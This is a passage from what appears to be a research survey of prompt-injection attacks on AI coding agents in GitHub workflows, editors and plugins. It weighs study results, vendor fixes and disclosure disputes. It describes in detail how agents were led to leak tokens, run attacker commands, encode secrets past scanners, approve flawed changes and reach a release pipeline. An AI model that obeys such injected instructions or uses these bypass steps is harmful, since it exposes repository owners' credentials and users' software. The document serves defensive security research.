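| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
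| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Attacks through configuration files succeeded against seven of the nine models. For each of those seven, Isbarov and colleagues compared the two routes on both attacks, keeping the model, workflow and instruction the same. Only the file worked in 10 of the 14 comparisons, and both routes worked in the other four. For example, all three Gemini models followed the instruction to steal the Google key in all five runs when it came in GEMINI.md, but in none when it came in the pull request's description.

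The wording of the attacks doesn't seem to explain the difference. For each route, the researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, then ran every paraphrase once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 paraphrases placed in configuration files worked, and all 20 placed in descriptions failed.

The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both file attacks, but Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, followed the instructions in both files. All three companies have released newer models since, so the table doesn't describe their current products. A public contest also gives some reason to doubt that greater capability alone makes a model more resistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5%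 to 8.5%, and a model's family and training mattered more than its general capability.

The software around the model also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attacker's action in 86.7% of 30 cases when it ran inside the agent OpenClaw and the instructions were in AGENTS.md. Inside Claude Code, with the instructions in CLAUDE.md, the rate was 13.3%. Some of the gap may come from Claude Code getting less done overall, since it completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 83.3% for OpenClaw. Sonnet 4.5 followed both of GitInject's files, but the low rate in Claude Code shows that it doesn't follow every instruction in a CLAUDE.md.

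In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested whether a planted file could make agents write insecure code, using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two others. The files presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering. Across the three models, they changed the share of secure code by between −8 and +6 percentage points, in no consistent direction. With 36 tasks and one run of each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, which would give an attentive developer some warning. A corrupted review is less likely to give a warning, because the attacker only needs the reviewer to leave out one flaw.

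Maintainers still cannot ignore pull-request text, despite its weak results. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that stock phrases did little to sway AI reviewers, but refined, persuasive descriptions won approval for 32 of 33 changes that reintroduced old vulnerabilities. The descriptions contained arguments that the change was safe rather than orders to approve it, so training a model to refuse injected orders may not help much.

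### How closely the tests match real projects

Isbarov and colleagues changed one of the vendors' published workflows, switching the trigger in Google's example from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`. The original trigger withholds the project's secrets from a stranger's fork, and Google documents the `pull_request_target` option with a security warning. The Gemini results therefore apply to owners who have made the same switch. GitHub blocks that trigger by default, which should reduce the number of such owners.

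The Claude and Codex reviewers stayed on the `pull_request` trigger, so on a real project a run from a stranger's fork would normally lack the key needed to call the model. Even if the agent did run, it could leak only a read-only token, which is of little use on a public project because anyone can already read the code. A corrupted review would still matter, because it could mislead the maintainers whatever the token's permissions.

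Anthropic's action also limits who can trigger it. According to *Security*, a page of the action's documentation, only people with write access to a repository can do so by default, and the setting that lets others trigger it is risky. The issue-sorting workflow in the GitInject tests used that setting to let anyone trigger the action.

The action may also have changed since the tests. In *fix*, a patch proposed in April, a developer called mahangu (2026) wrote that the action already replaced a pull request's top-level CLAUDE.md with the base branch's copy before starting the agent. The action did not replace copies in subfolders, which Claude Code also loads, and the patch was meant to fix that. GitInject's results for Claude may therefore not hold for every version of the action. Isbarov and colleagues told GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the vulnerabilities before publishing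 and accept that any of the results may have changed in response.

### Repeats on GitLab and Hugging Face

Configuration-file injection needs only a step that puts the attacker's file where the agent will load it, so it isn't limited to GitHub. To check this, the researchers moved two of the Claude Code attacks to GitLab, another code-hosting service, and to Hugging Face, a model-sharing hub. They wrote these workflows themselves, so the results don't cover GitLab's own AI product.

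| Attack and route | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted review, CLAUDE.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupted review, pull-request text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Stolen token, CLAUDE.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Stolen token, pull-request text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The file worked every time on all three platforms. On Hugging Face, the token theft also worked through ordinary pull-request text. Isbarov and colleagues suggest that the Hugging Face agent may give a stranger's pull-request description the same authority as the owner's file, but they didn't examine the agent closely enough to confirm this. If they are right, a model's apparent resistance to pull-request text depends partly on how the platform assembles the prompt.

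### Why simulated tests missed the attacks

Many researchers test agents in simulators, which intercept the agent's commands and return made-up results. This is cheaper and safer than running a real pipeline. Isbarov and colleagues adapted ten pipeline attacks and control tasks for three well-known simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the simulators' verdicts with the results of live runs on GitHub. The comparison covered 69 attack channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a job for the agent. In the live runs, 14 channels worked and 55 failed.

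AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 successful attacks, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. The simulated machines had no token saved by a checkout step, no keys in a running program and no GitHub tool logged in to the project's account, so an agent that followed the attacker's instructions had nothing to steal. The simulators also left out the step in which the agent's program loads CLAUDE.md as the owner's instructions, so they couldn't reproduce the corrupted reviews.

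AgentDojo also predicted success for 8 of the 55 channels that failed in reality, because it didn't reproduce the real runner's restrictions. The live sandbox removed some secrets before the agent's commands could read them and blocked connections to outside servers.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this, because the attacks failed in 55 of the 69 channels. A program that labeled every attack harmless would therefore have agreed with the live result for 79.7% of channels. InjecAgent and ToolEmu also agreed for 79.7%, and AgentDojo for 73.9%.

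The choice of tasks contributed much to the miss rates of 71% and 100%, because six of the ten tasks depended on features that only a live runner had. The rates therefore shouldn't be treated as general error rates for simulators. AgentDojo's miss rate is also based on only fourteen cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 88%. The researchers note that the simulators weren't designed for pipelines and that adding the missing features would narrow the gap.

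An attack that the researchers dropped is perhaps a better argument for live testing. It planted instructions in the error log of a failing test, which an agent read to repair the code. When the researchers ran the attack from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they ran it from a stranger's fork, the workflow never started, because it first checks a piece of information that GitHub omits for forks. A simulator would probably have reported a serious vulnerability that no outsider could exploit.

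### What five runs can establish

Language models vary so much between runs that five runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. Isbarov and colleagues express this uncertainty with the Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples. If an attack never succeeds in n runs, the upper end of the interval is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For five runs, this is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43%. An attack with a true success rate of 43% would still fail all five runs about 6% of the time. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

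This matters most for the models that appeared to resist, because a real attacker can send many pull requests. An attack that worked one time in ten would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. By the same formula, lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 73 runs without a success.

The true rates are probably closer to 0% or 100% than these limits, though. For each model, every attack on GitHub either worked in all five runs or failed in all five. If many of the true rates had been near 40%, mixed results would have been common. The paraphrase tests also support this, but only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two attacks. They don't show how Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 would respond to a file written specifically to get past them.

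### Coding editors with a developer present

Configuration files can also mislead the AI inside a developer's editor. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025, revised April 2026) tested the editor Cursor and GitHub Copilot within Visual Studio Code. In this attack, the developer has already added the malicious file to the project, perhaps from an online collection of coding rules, and then asks the AI for help. The AI works on the developer's computer while the developer is there to notice anything odd. In GitInject, the file arrives with a stranger's proposal and the agent works unattended.

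The researchers built a test program, AIShellJack, with 314 malicious instructions that covered 70 known attack techniques, from searching for passwords to creating user accounts. It planted each instruction in a rules file, opened a real project and prompted the editor to reorganise the code according to the rules. The editors could run commands without user approval.

When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on which of the five projects was tested. On one of these projects, the researchers compared Cursor and Copilot using the same models. Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out roughly three quarters in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot. As in *AutoRedClaw*, the same model's safety varied with the software it was used in.

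The 84% isn't comparable with GitInject's five out of five, because Liu and colleagues ran many different instructions once each, while Isbarov and colleagues repeated a few. AIShellJack also counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a relevant malicious command, even if the command didn't achieve its full purpose. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had run to completion. The models date from mid-2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

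Wording mattered far more here than in GitInject's paraphrase tests. In a trial with 20 of the instructions, between 0 and 19 worked, depending on how the rules file introduced them.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of the attack that could bypass the editor's approval prompt, which lets a developer refuse a strange command. The rules file told the AI to write the malicious commands into the project's source code, where they would run whenever the developer ran the program, without another request for permission. In 277 of 314 tests (88%), the resulting file contained the commands.

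## Demonstrated attacks on commercial coding agents

Isbarov and colleagues attacked agents in repositories they had built for the purpose. Other researchers have attacked products as shipped, or the vendors' own pipelines, and reported the results to the vendors. Each success shows that an attack was possible in one configuration, but not how often real attackers use it. Most of these researchers work for firms that sell security products, so their claims about how many people are at risk deserve more caution than their descriptions of the attacks.

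### Text in issues and pull requests

In December 2025 the security company Aikido described a weakness it had found in several AI-assisted workflows. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* illustrates it with a workflow from Google's repository for its command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI. The workflow used Gemini to sort new issues and copied each issue's title and body into the prompt.

Google had limited the agent to a handful of commands, such as viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The agent also had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a repository token with write permission. Daelman's test issue began with a complaint about a login button, followed by a passage disguised as an extra instruction from GEMINI.md. The agent followed this instruction and used its permitted editing command to write the secrets into the issue's text. On a public project, anyone could have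 read them.

Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with dummy credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Daelman calls this the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a pipeline. That description is fair in that the test used a real company's workflow file, but Aikido did not compromise the company's running pipeline. Aikido also says at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected, but it doesn't name them and acknowledges that only some of the workflows it found have a confirmed route to exploitation.

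The attacks depended largely on settings that owners had loosened. By default, people without write access cannot start a Claude workflow. Daelman found that once an owner let them, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged repository token, even if Claude fetched the issue itself instead of receiving it in the prompt. Codex has the same default restriction, but an attack on it also required the owner to weaken a second setting.

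Four months later, a single attack affected products from three vendors. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits it to Aonan Guan, a security engineer, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan named it Comment and Control, a play on the "command and control" servers through which attackers direct hijacked machines. GitHub took the place of those servers in this attack, since the instructions arrived and the secrets left through ordinary GitHub posts.

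ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, which begins with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. The action copied the pull request's title into the prompt and put no limit on the agent's tools. It also gave the agent all of its environment variables, the named settings where pipelines usually keep secrets. A hostile title alone made the agent collect the Anthropic key and the repository token, which the action then published as a "finding" in its review. The same output appeared in the run's log, where few maintainers would notice it.

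Against Google's Gemini CLI Action, Guan used an issue title followed by increasingly forceful comments, and the agent posted its Gemini key in public.

GitHub's Copilot agent was the hardest target. A maintainer assigns it an issue, and it opens a pull request with a solution. GitHub had protected it with a filter that removed secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, a scanner that checked its changes for secrets, and a firewall that blocked most outside servers. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, so the person assigning the issue saw only a harmless request. The filter didn't cover other programs on the same machine, so the agent took the secrets from those. It encoded them so that the scanner wouldn't recognise them, then uploaded them to GitHub, which the firewall had to allow. The pull request contained four credentials.

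The attack on Anthropic's reviewer works from a stranger's fork only if the repository's owner has chosen a trigger that supplies secrets. The Copilot attack requires someone to assign the issue to Copilot.

Anthropic blocked the specific command Guan had used and added security advice to its documentation. Guan objects that other commands reveal the same information, and recommends a list of permitted actions instead of a list of blocked ones. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan showed it the filter's code from the product, and said it was exploring further restrictions. Google accepted its report and paid a reward, but Guan doesn't describe a fix.

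*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026), published on 1 June by a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, describes a weakness in how Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose action, checked who could start a run. Users needed write access to the repository, but the check let through every GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that the project's administrators had installed it. However, anyone can register an app, and an app can open an issue on any public repository, even if the owner hasn't installed it. A stranger could therefore start runs that the owner had reserved for trusted people.

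RyotaK also had to get the agent to follow the instructions in the issue, and did so by making the issue description resemble an error message. Claude Code responded as if it had failed to read the issue, and tried to recover by running the commands in the description. It read the secrets in its environment and wrote them into the issue.

The most valuable credentials were those the action uses to prove its identity to Anthropic's server. An attacker who had them could request a token with permission to change the project's code and workflow files. Anthropic ran a similar workflow on the action's own repository. According to RyotaK, an attacker could therefore have used the same method to alter the action and reach every project that uses it. Anthropic fixed the faulty check on 16 January, four days after the report.

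A related problem took longer. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues allowed anyone to start it, and many projects had copied the example. The action also posted a summary of each run on a public page. RyotaK worked out how an attacker could combine these with a second, more powerful workflow:

1. The attacker opens an issue that persuades the agent to include its repository token in the public summary. This token can edit issues but can't change code.
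2. The attacker waits until a maintainer opens an issue asking Claude for help, then uses the token to rewrite it before the agent reads it.
3. The agent treats the altered text as the maintainer's request. This time it runs with credentials that lead to full control of the repository.

Anthropic needed several rounds of fixes between February and April because RyotaK kept finding ways around them. It turned off the public summary by default, removed secrets from the environment of the commands Claude Code runs, and made the action ignore any issue or comment edited after the run had started. Meanwhile, on 17 February, someone exploited a similar misconfiguration in the pipeline of the coding agent Cline.

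RyotaK advises owners to upgrade to version 1.0.94 or later. Having reported around 50 other ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, RyotaK still recommends against letting outsiders start the action at all. On 5 June, Microsoft (2026) described another flaw in the same action. An attacker who could influence the agent might use its file-reading tool to access sensitive files on the runner.

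All of these attacks used issue or pull-request text, which mostly failed in the GitInject tests. The results are compatible because the methods differed. Isbarov and colleagues ran a small set of prepared attacks and counted the failures, while Guan and RyotaK were looking for one text that worked and could keep revising it, as a real attacker would. None of the write-ups of these attacks gives a success rate, so they show that the vendors' defences had gaps but not that this kind of attack works reliably.

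### From an issue to a software release

On 11 November 2026 the security company Depi published the most ambitious of these attacks in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026). Worty and Madder are the working names of Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse. Their attack began with the workflow that labels new issues in OpenAI's Codex repository, which any GitHub user could trigger under the workflow's settings. Wang and colleagues analysed the prompt of the same workflow.

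A hostile issue made the agent run commands. The researchers then escaped the agent's restricted environment and obtained temporary credentials from the runner. With those credentials, an attacker could poison the cache of a more privileged build and, through it, reach the release process for Codex's official package on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. Developers download that package millions of times a month. npm can accept a release because it comes from an approved workflow, so an attacker who controlled that workflow wouldn't need a stored password.

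Worty and Madder write that they gained control over what could be published to the real package, and stress that this was "not a test environment". *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, gives a narrower account, in which Depi ran the commands and extracted the credentials in its own test environment and did not confirm the release of a malicious version. The tests also gave the agent more freedom to write files than OpenAI's public workflow did. GitHub had restricted cache writing by untrusted runs in June, so the poisoning step would have depended on the workflow's exact permissions.

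Antipov's version is safer to rely on, because an attack chain this long fails if any step fails, and nobody has shown every step working in OpenAI's original configuration. The finding is still serious, since a stranger's issue did reach an agent that could run commands in the repository of a very widely used product.

OpenAI replaced the agent with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands, a more thorough fix than blocking a command. A hostile issue may still end up with the wrong label, but the model can no longer act on the runner. Antipov reports no evidence that anyone tampered with the npm package, and Codex users didn't need to install anything.

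### Trusted plugins and clean-looking repositories

Some attacks need no access to the vendor's pipeline because developers download the malicious material onto their own machines. Coding agents accept plugins (packages that add instructions or tools), which developers usually get from online marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code, to stop the plugin's owner from changing the code after review.

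AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman, 17 September 2026) reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't enforce the pin to a plugin's approved version. Constantin (2026) explains that the agents requested the approved snapshot but never checked what they received. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. The plugin then ran with the developer's access to files, keys and company systems.

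AIR describes this as a "zero-click" attack. The victim doesn't have to do anything when the code changes, but must already have installed a plugin, and the attacker must control that plugin's repository. AIR argues that gaining this control is easy. In earlier research, it counted 925 add-ons, used by 134,000 agents, that could be hijacked through their repositories. Those are the company's own figures, and it sells a plugin marketplace that it says Plugin4Shell didn't affect. AIR also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, though RyotaK's finding has a good claim to that description.

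The fix is a single check in which the agent compares the code it received against the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic added this check in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. When Constantin wrote on 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided against fixing Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A marketplace can't fully make up for a missing fix, because the faulty step happens inside the agent.

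An attacker may not need a plugin, as Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) showed on 25 June in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI. They built an ordinary-looking project and asked Claude Code to get it running. The agent installed the project's components and tried to use it, which produced an error message with an instruction for the user to run a set-up command first. The agent ran the command, which called a script that fetched a setting from an outside record the attacker controlled and executed that setting as a command. This gave the attacker a live connection to the developer's machine, access to every key in the environment and the means to install something more permanent.

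Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch it. The second claim goes too far, because a script that executes whatever it downloads is suspicious in itself, and a careful reviewer would question it. They are right that nobody could learn from the repository what the script would run, since the attacker could change the download at any time without touching the project.

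The attack would also work on a person who followed the same instructions, and many developers run strangers' set-up scripts without reading them. Using an agent removes the one point at which someone might have read the script. The attack is also hard for prompt-injection defences to handle, because the agent followed a plausible error message that didn't tell it to ignore its owner or reveal a secret. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the developer what a set-up command will do, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script downloads. Neither they nor SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports a response from Anthropic.

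### The dispute over disclosure

A company that fixes a flaw in software other people install often publishes a security advisory and obtains a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to securityv0 (2026), none of the three Comment and Control findings received a CVE number. The vendors treated them as product bugs and handled them through their reward programmes.

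The objection to this is that people on old versions may not learn that they need to update. Many projects pin the actions they use to an exact version, which protects them if someone hijacks a later release. But they then don't receive a fix until a maintainer chooses to update, often because of an advisory. Without an advisory, a project could keep running a vulnerable reviewer for years.

The vendors, as Guan quotes them, say some of this is how the products work. Anthropic replied that its security reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub called the exposure of Copilot's secrets a "previously identified architectural limitation". This position has some merit, because CVE entries suit faults that an update can fix, and an agent that reads strangers' text stays open to injection after every update. On this view, the warning belongs in the documentation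 rather than a CVE entry.

The argument is weaker for the flaws that Guan reported. Anthropic rated the flaw in its action as critical and changed the action in response, so an advisory could have told owners whether their version included the change. The catalogue can include such flaws. The one that Tenable found in Claude Code Action, involving the `.mcp.json` file, has a CVE number and a listed fix.

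Documentation also did not work very well as a warning. On its security page, Anthropic advised owners to let outsiders start the action only in workflows with very limited permissions, such as those that label issues. Anthropic's own example workflow followed this advice, and RyotaK still found a way to steal the token. A workflow that follows the advice still gives a stranger's text to an agent that holds a paid API key.

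The payments were also contentious. The table shows what the vendors paid and any severity score on CVSS, a standard scale that runs to 10.

| Product or workflow | Reported by | CVSS score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Guan | 9.4 | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Guan | None reported | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Guan | None reported | $500 |
| Claude Code Action | RyotaK | 7.8 | $4,800 |
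| Codex issue labeller | Worty and Madder | None published | $1,000 at first, final sum undecided in mid-November |

Anthropic paid 48 times as much for the finding with the lower severity score, so severity clearly wasn't the only factor in the reward. RyotaK argues that rewards for this kind of research are too small for the damage such flaws could do, and expects more incidents unless the rewards improve.

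A missing advisory matters more when users have to act themselves. OpenAI could repair its issue labeller on its own, so users would have had nothing to do in response to a CVE. The Plugin4Shell fix reaches users only when they update the agent on their own machines, and those still using Gemini CLI will have to replace it.

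## Studies of public workflows and hidden instructions

Demonstrations like Guan's and RyotaK's prove that particular workflows were vulnerable, but they don't show how many other public workflows have the same weakness or how often anyone tries to exploit it. Wang and colleagues looked for the weakness in more than 13,000 workflow files and found hundreds of exploitable workflows. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub posts for hidden instructions to AI and found 43 attacks.

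### Tracing a stranger's text through a workflow

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, a long-established way of finding security flaws. The program marks every value that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, as tainted, then marks everything in the workflow that a tainted value flows into. It reports a flaw if a tainted value reaches a sensitive operation and no check along the way blocks outsiders.

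Ordinary taint tracking doesn't work reliably on a language model, because the model's answer may contain none of the words in the prompt, even when the prompt determined the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore treat everything a model writes as tainted if its prompt included an outsider's text. Without this rule, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 workflows that they eventually judged exploitable.

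The workflow that labels issues in OpenAI's Codex project contains both patterns the researchers looked for. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, a hostile issue steers what the agent does on the runner. In the prompt-to-script pattern, the issue changes the agent's final message and so controls the script that applies the labels. This second kind of attack can do harm even when the model has no tools.

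The workflow's settings let any GitHub user start it, so nothing blocked either path. OpenAI acknowledged the report, and Depi's researchers later used the same workflow as the entry point for their attack.

TaintAWI counts several kinds of check as protection, including a list of permitted users and a requirement that a maintainer first add a label. It does not count a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions, because the attacker can argue against that sentence in the same prompt.

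### How many workflows an outsider could exploit

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 public repositories. In 881 of them, an outsider's text could flow to a sensitive operation. An effective check protected 362 of these, and TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed every report by hand, rejected 23 as false alarms and judged the other 496 exploitable, or about 3.7% of all the workflows. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, but nobody had fixed them.

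The researchers judged workflows "exploitable" by reading the files, without attacking anyone's project. This judgement assumes that the model will follow the injected text, but many models didn't when Isbarov and colleagues put instructions in issues. Some of the workflows may also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing secret.

The share also varies widely between actions around the 3.7% average. The table compares five common actions, with shares calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts.

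| Action | Workflows in the sample | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Inference (GitHub) | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| Claude Code Base Action (Anthropic) | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Codex Action (OpenAI) | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

AI Inference, which is not a coding agent, accounts for nearly four fifths of the exploitable cases. It sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer as text, so the danger depends on what a later script does with that text. Without AI Inference, the exploitable share of the sample falls to about 0.8%.

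Of TaintAWI's 519 reports, 93 came from copies of an early version of a template workflow that GitHub publishes. The template has a model summarise each new issue and then posts the summary with a shell command. The early version pasted the model's output directly into the command between quotation marks, so if the output contained a quotation mark, the shell could treat the rest as further commands. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but existing copies don't update automatically.

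Google's example workflow for sorting issues had a less serious flaw. Its script checked that the model had chosen valid labels, but not that it had named the right issue, so an attacker could use one issue to change the labels on another. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows based on this example or close variants of it. Google has since fixed the original.

Anthropic's main action probably has a low rate because its default settings stop outsiders from starting it. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues examined had a setting for who may start them, and among the ten most widely used, only Claude Code Action and Codex Action did. That proportion understates how common such controls are in use, because the 1,033 actions include 301 that turned out not to use a language model, and the two popular actions with controls appear in roughly 40% of the workflows in the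 sample.

The possible damage also varies. In 79% of the exploitable cases, the attacker could make changes on GitHub, some as minor as adding a wrong label. In 62%, the attacker could influence a shell command or another tool, which is far more serious on a runner that holds secrets. Many workflows fall into both groups.

Wang and colleagues then tried to warn the owners, giving priority to 187 of the unknown cases whose repositories had at least one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or a record of successful runs. They found no private way to report a vulnerability in 102 of those cases and sent full reports for the other 85. Maintainers responded to 26 and accepted or fixed 24. Eleven of the 26 responses concerned projects with fewer than ten stars, so a count of vulnerable workflows is a poor measure of how many people depend on them.

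The figure of 496 may also be too low. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real flaws that TaintAWI had missed. TaintAWI also starts from text such as titles, descriptions, comments and branch names. It doesn't follow a configuration file that arrives in a stranger's pull request, which was the most successful attack route in the GitInject tests.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it retrieve the text through restricted commands. TaintAWI would also miss outsiders' text that reaches the agent this way, because the text isn't in the prompt and the agent reads it only afterwards. Daelman found that this arrangement didn't protect Claude workflows that outsiders could start.

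Finally, the sample leaves out private repositories and many public ones. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counts more than 12,000 public workflows that use Claude Code Action, over twice as many as Wang and colleagues collected.

### Risky settings in agent configuration files

The harm from an injection depends partly on what the agent may do without asking. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,171 public repositories for risky settings in the files that configure coding agents. These files include instructions such as AGENTS.md, lists of MCP servers, permission settings and skills, which are reusable task instructions that sometimes come with scripts. Of the repositories, 2,660 were set-ups that combined at least two kinds of configuration, and 511 were collections of skills for other people to install.

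In 409 of the set-ups (15.4%), they found at least one of three security weaknesses:

| Weakness | Set-ups | Share of all set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server listed without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% |
| A skill that approves broad use of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% |
| Settings that approve a broad range of commands in advance | 67 | 2.5% |

Without a version number, the machine may download whichever version is current. If an attacker takes over the server's package and publishes a malicious release, that release can reach the agent without any change to the project's own files. Of the 1,063 set-ups that used MCP, 24.5% had this weakness. When the researchers also counted missing fields and formatting errors, the total rose to 475 set-ups (17.9%). The same checks flagged 35 of the skill collections (6.8%).

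A second program repeated the scanner's checks, an AI model judged disputed cases, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. Both programs wrongly treated permission to use a file-search command as permission to run any program, because that command can start others. According to Claude Code's documentation, it doesn't automatically approve that use, so Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings. The same team wrote both programs from the same rules, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a finding is correct.

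These figures describe settings in files, and nobody tested whether an attacker could exploit those settings. An owner may have granted a broad permission on purpose and run the agent in an isolated environment. The 15.4% is not an estimate for GitHub as a whole, because the researchers found repositories through topic labels, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, then excluded those that contained only instruction files.

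### Searching GitHub for hidden instructions

An agent that receives the raw text of a GitHub post also reads its HTML comments, which a maintainer doesn't see on the rendered page. Guan's attack on Copilot hid its instructions in these comments.

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million in all. To include comments and cover an earlier period, they added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The archive is incomplete, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues they had collected directly.

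The researchers searched one month of posts for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Some were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", others were security reports that quoted attacks, and a few were tests of injection detectors. The method worked badly because many people discuss prompt injection on GitHub, and a real attacker can choose other words or another language.

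They therefore searched for all hidden text, regardless of content, and found it in about 4.9 million posts (3.4%). One language model narrowed these to 34,448 posts with possible instructions to an AI, and a stronger one narrowed them to 13,141. The researchers then removed 7,890 posts whose hidden text came entirely from the project's own templates. GitHub copies a template into each new issue or pull request, so the text looks as if the contributor had hidden it. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 posts by hand and kept 2,281, from 435 repositories.

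That is about 16 per million posts, which *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* compares with roughly 13 per million web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). The similarity may be a coincidence, because the web study relied on phrases and would have missed different cases.

The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 posts as attacks, but when the researchers reviewed the posts by hand, they confirmed only 32 of these. They found another 11 attacks among posts that the model had put in a milder category. Relying on the model alone would have produced a count more than twenty times the confirmed number and missed about a quarter of the real attacks.

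### What people hide for AI to read

Most of the hidden text was harmless or useful. Nakibly and Babo sorted it into four uses, according to who wrote it and whose agent it addressed.

| Use | Posts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | 16% | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
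| Restricting or identifying other people's agents | 345 | 15% | An order not to edit the part of a form meant for a human |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | An order to reveal the agent's secrets |

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million posts. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 were attempts to make the agent do something else for the attacker, and eight were attempts to forge its decision, for example by telling an issue-sorting agent that someone had already approved the issue.

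The most elaborate hidden instruction was in a comment concealed in an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project. It instructed the agent that detects duplicate issues to use its shell tool to copy the repository token into a variable with an innocent name. The copy was encoded in a form that GitHub's log filter wouldn't recognise, so a later step that printed the variable would have leaked the token.

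Another attack used only a written request, with no technical trick. A small game bot on the chat service Discord passes its users' feature requests to a coding agent through GitHub issues. One requester asked for a new command that would also award them a million points, and told the agent to keep the award secret during review.

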